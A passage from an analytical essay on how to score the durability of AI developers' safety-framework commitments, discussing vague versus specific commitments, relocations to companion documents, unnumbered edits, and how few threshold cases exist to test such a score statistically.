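One remedy is to score only the commitments that someone could catch the company breaking. For each commitment, two readers would each try to describe an action that would violate it, and the scorer would leave out the commitment if they couldn't. Suppose a framework has 30 vague commitments and ten specific ones, and the company weakens five of the specific ones. Its survival is 35/40, or 0.88, if every commitment counts, but 5/10, or 0.5, if only the specific ones do. The scorer should also report how many commitments were left out, since a framework with only one specific commitment could score 1 if that commitment survived.

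A company can also pad its text with easy promises so that later losses look smaller. Meta's version 2 added 57 commitments to the original 49. This score didn't exist then, and I have no reason to think Meta was padding, but dropping ten of the original commitments would now count as a loss of about one in ten instead of one in five. Tracking the original commitments separately avoids this problem.

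Commitments moved to a companion document are harder to handle. Zhu counts them as lost, a rule that has made little difference so far. Only eight of the 306 changes to existing commitments are relocations, and excluding them leaves the share of weakenings at 75 percent.

But a companion document might bind a company more tightly than its main policy does. California's fines cover Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, so moving a commitment there could give it legal force. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that this document is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally, according to Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It has also changed more often than the main policy, with three revisions in its first 258 days, or 4.2 a year. The first changed the risk tiers in all four of its categories, though Anthropic has since withdrawn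 that version.

Anthropic handles its Frontier Safety Roadmap more openly, keeping an archive of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed, with the original wording and target date of each. A scorer can therefore tell whether a goal disappeared because the company met it. But the Roadmap's goals are not binding, so a firm commitment moved there would still be weaker than before.

A fair rule would be to track a commitment when it moves to another document, and count it as surviving only if the new wording is as strong, the new document is as hard to change, and its earlier versions remain public.

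The same rule should apply to promises made outside the framework. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. These practices are demanding, but OpenAI could replace the post describing them next month. They should get no points for procedure or survival until they are in a document with a rule for how it can be revised.

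Unnumbered edits are the easiest trick to catch, because a program can download each framework every day and check whether the file's hash has changed. Someone still has to read the changes to see whether they matter. Magic, for example, replaced the benchmark scores it had used to explain one of its thresholds but left the threshold unchanged. Meta made one labelled revision in 1.58 years, or 0.6 a year, but it also made material edits under the old version number. Counting those edits as a second revision doubles its rate to 1.3 a year.

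### Checking whether the score predicts anything

The existing record gives some reason to doubt that the survival of commitments is a stable trait of a company. If it were, the share of commitments a company weakened in one revision should help to predict the share in the next. In successive revisions, xAI's shares were 2, 40, 2 and 50 percent, Google DeepMind's fell from 52 to 15 percent, and Anthropic's fell from 81 to 7 percent. The share in one revision seems to be a poor predictor of the share in the next, though a small revision may naturally follow a large one to tidy it up.

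To test the score properly, researchers would have to save a copy of each framework, score it, and write down how likely each commitment is to hold before any model reaches one of the thresholds. A year after a model reached one, independent readers would record whether each commitment that applied was still in the text and whether the company had followed it. The score would be useful if its predictions were more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that every commitment at every company has the same chance of holding.

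Researchers should save the text before anyone knows which threshold a model will reach next. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy since the previous report. A researcher who used the version in force when a model reached a threshold might miss the most important change.

Anthropic's determination in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold would be a good case to score. Version 3.4 of its policy had been in force for 125 days by then. By late 2027, readers could check whether the company had carried out its plans for this situation, including those for security research.

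There is already some evidence on security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and begun moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Moving senior engineers means giving up some of their work on building models, so it is better evidence than a promise. But the figures come from Anthropic. Its chief executive also presented the work as part of a new and higher standard, so it is hard to tell how much of it the existing policy would have produced.

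The case also shows how hard it can be to date the start of a test. The determination relied on forecasts that outsiders cannot see, and Zinner found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, which would start the test almost four months earlier, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. A company that never admits to reaching a threshold would never face the test, so an outside evaluator should also be able to start it.

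OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra provides a second case, but two companies are far too few to test the score. A worthless score would rank two companies correctly half the time, three companies 17 percent of the time, and four about 4 percent of the time. So at least four developers would have to reach a threshold, and the score would have to rank them all correctly, for the result to meet the usual standard of significance. If all twelve developers with frameworks reached a threshold, a rank correlation of about 0.59 would be enough.

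Counting commitments instead of companies helps less than one might expect, because the same executives decide on all of a company's commitments and tend to keep or break them together. If the outcomes of any two commitments have a correlation of 0.3, 40 commitments from one company carry about as much information as three independent ones.

Researchers could learn more by comparing commitments within a single framework. They could test whether specific commitments hold better than vague ones, or whether commitments that have survived one revision are more likely to survive the next. Commitments in the same framework face the same executives and competitive pressure, so differences between companies would not distort the result. These tests would help people decide which commitments deserve trust, but would not provide weights for comparing companies. With twelve developers and few thresholds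 reached, researchers will have to justify any weights for the three components by argument for some time.
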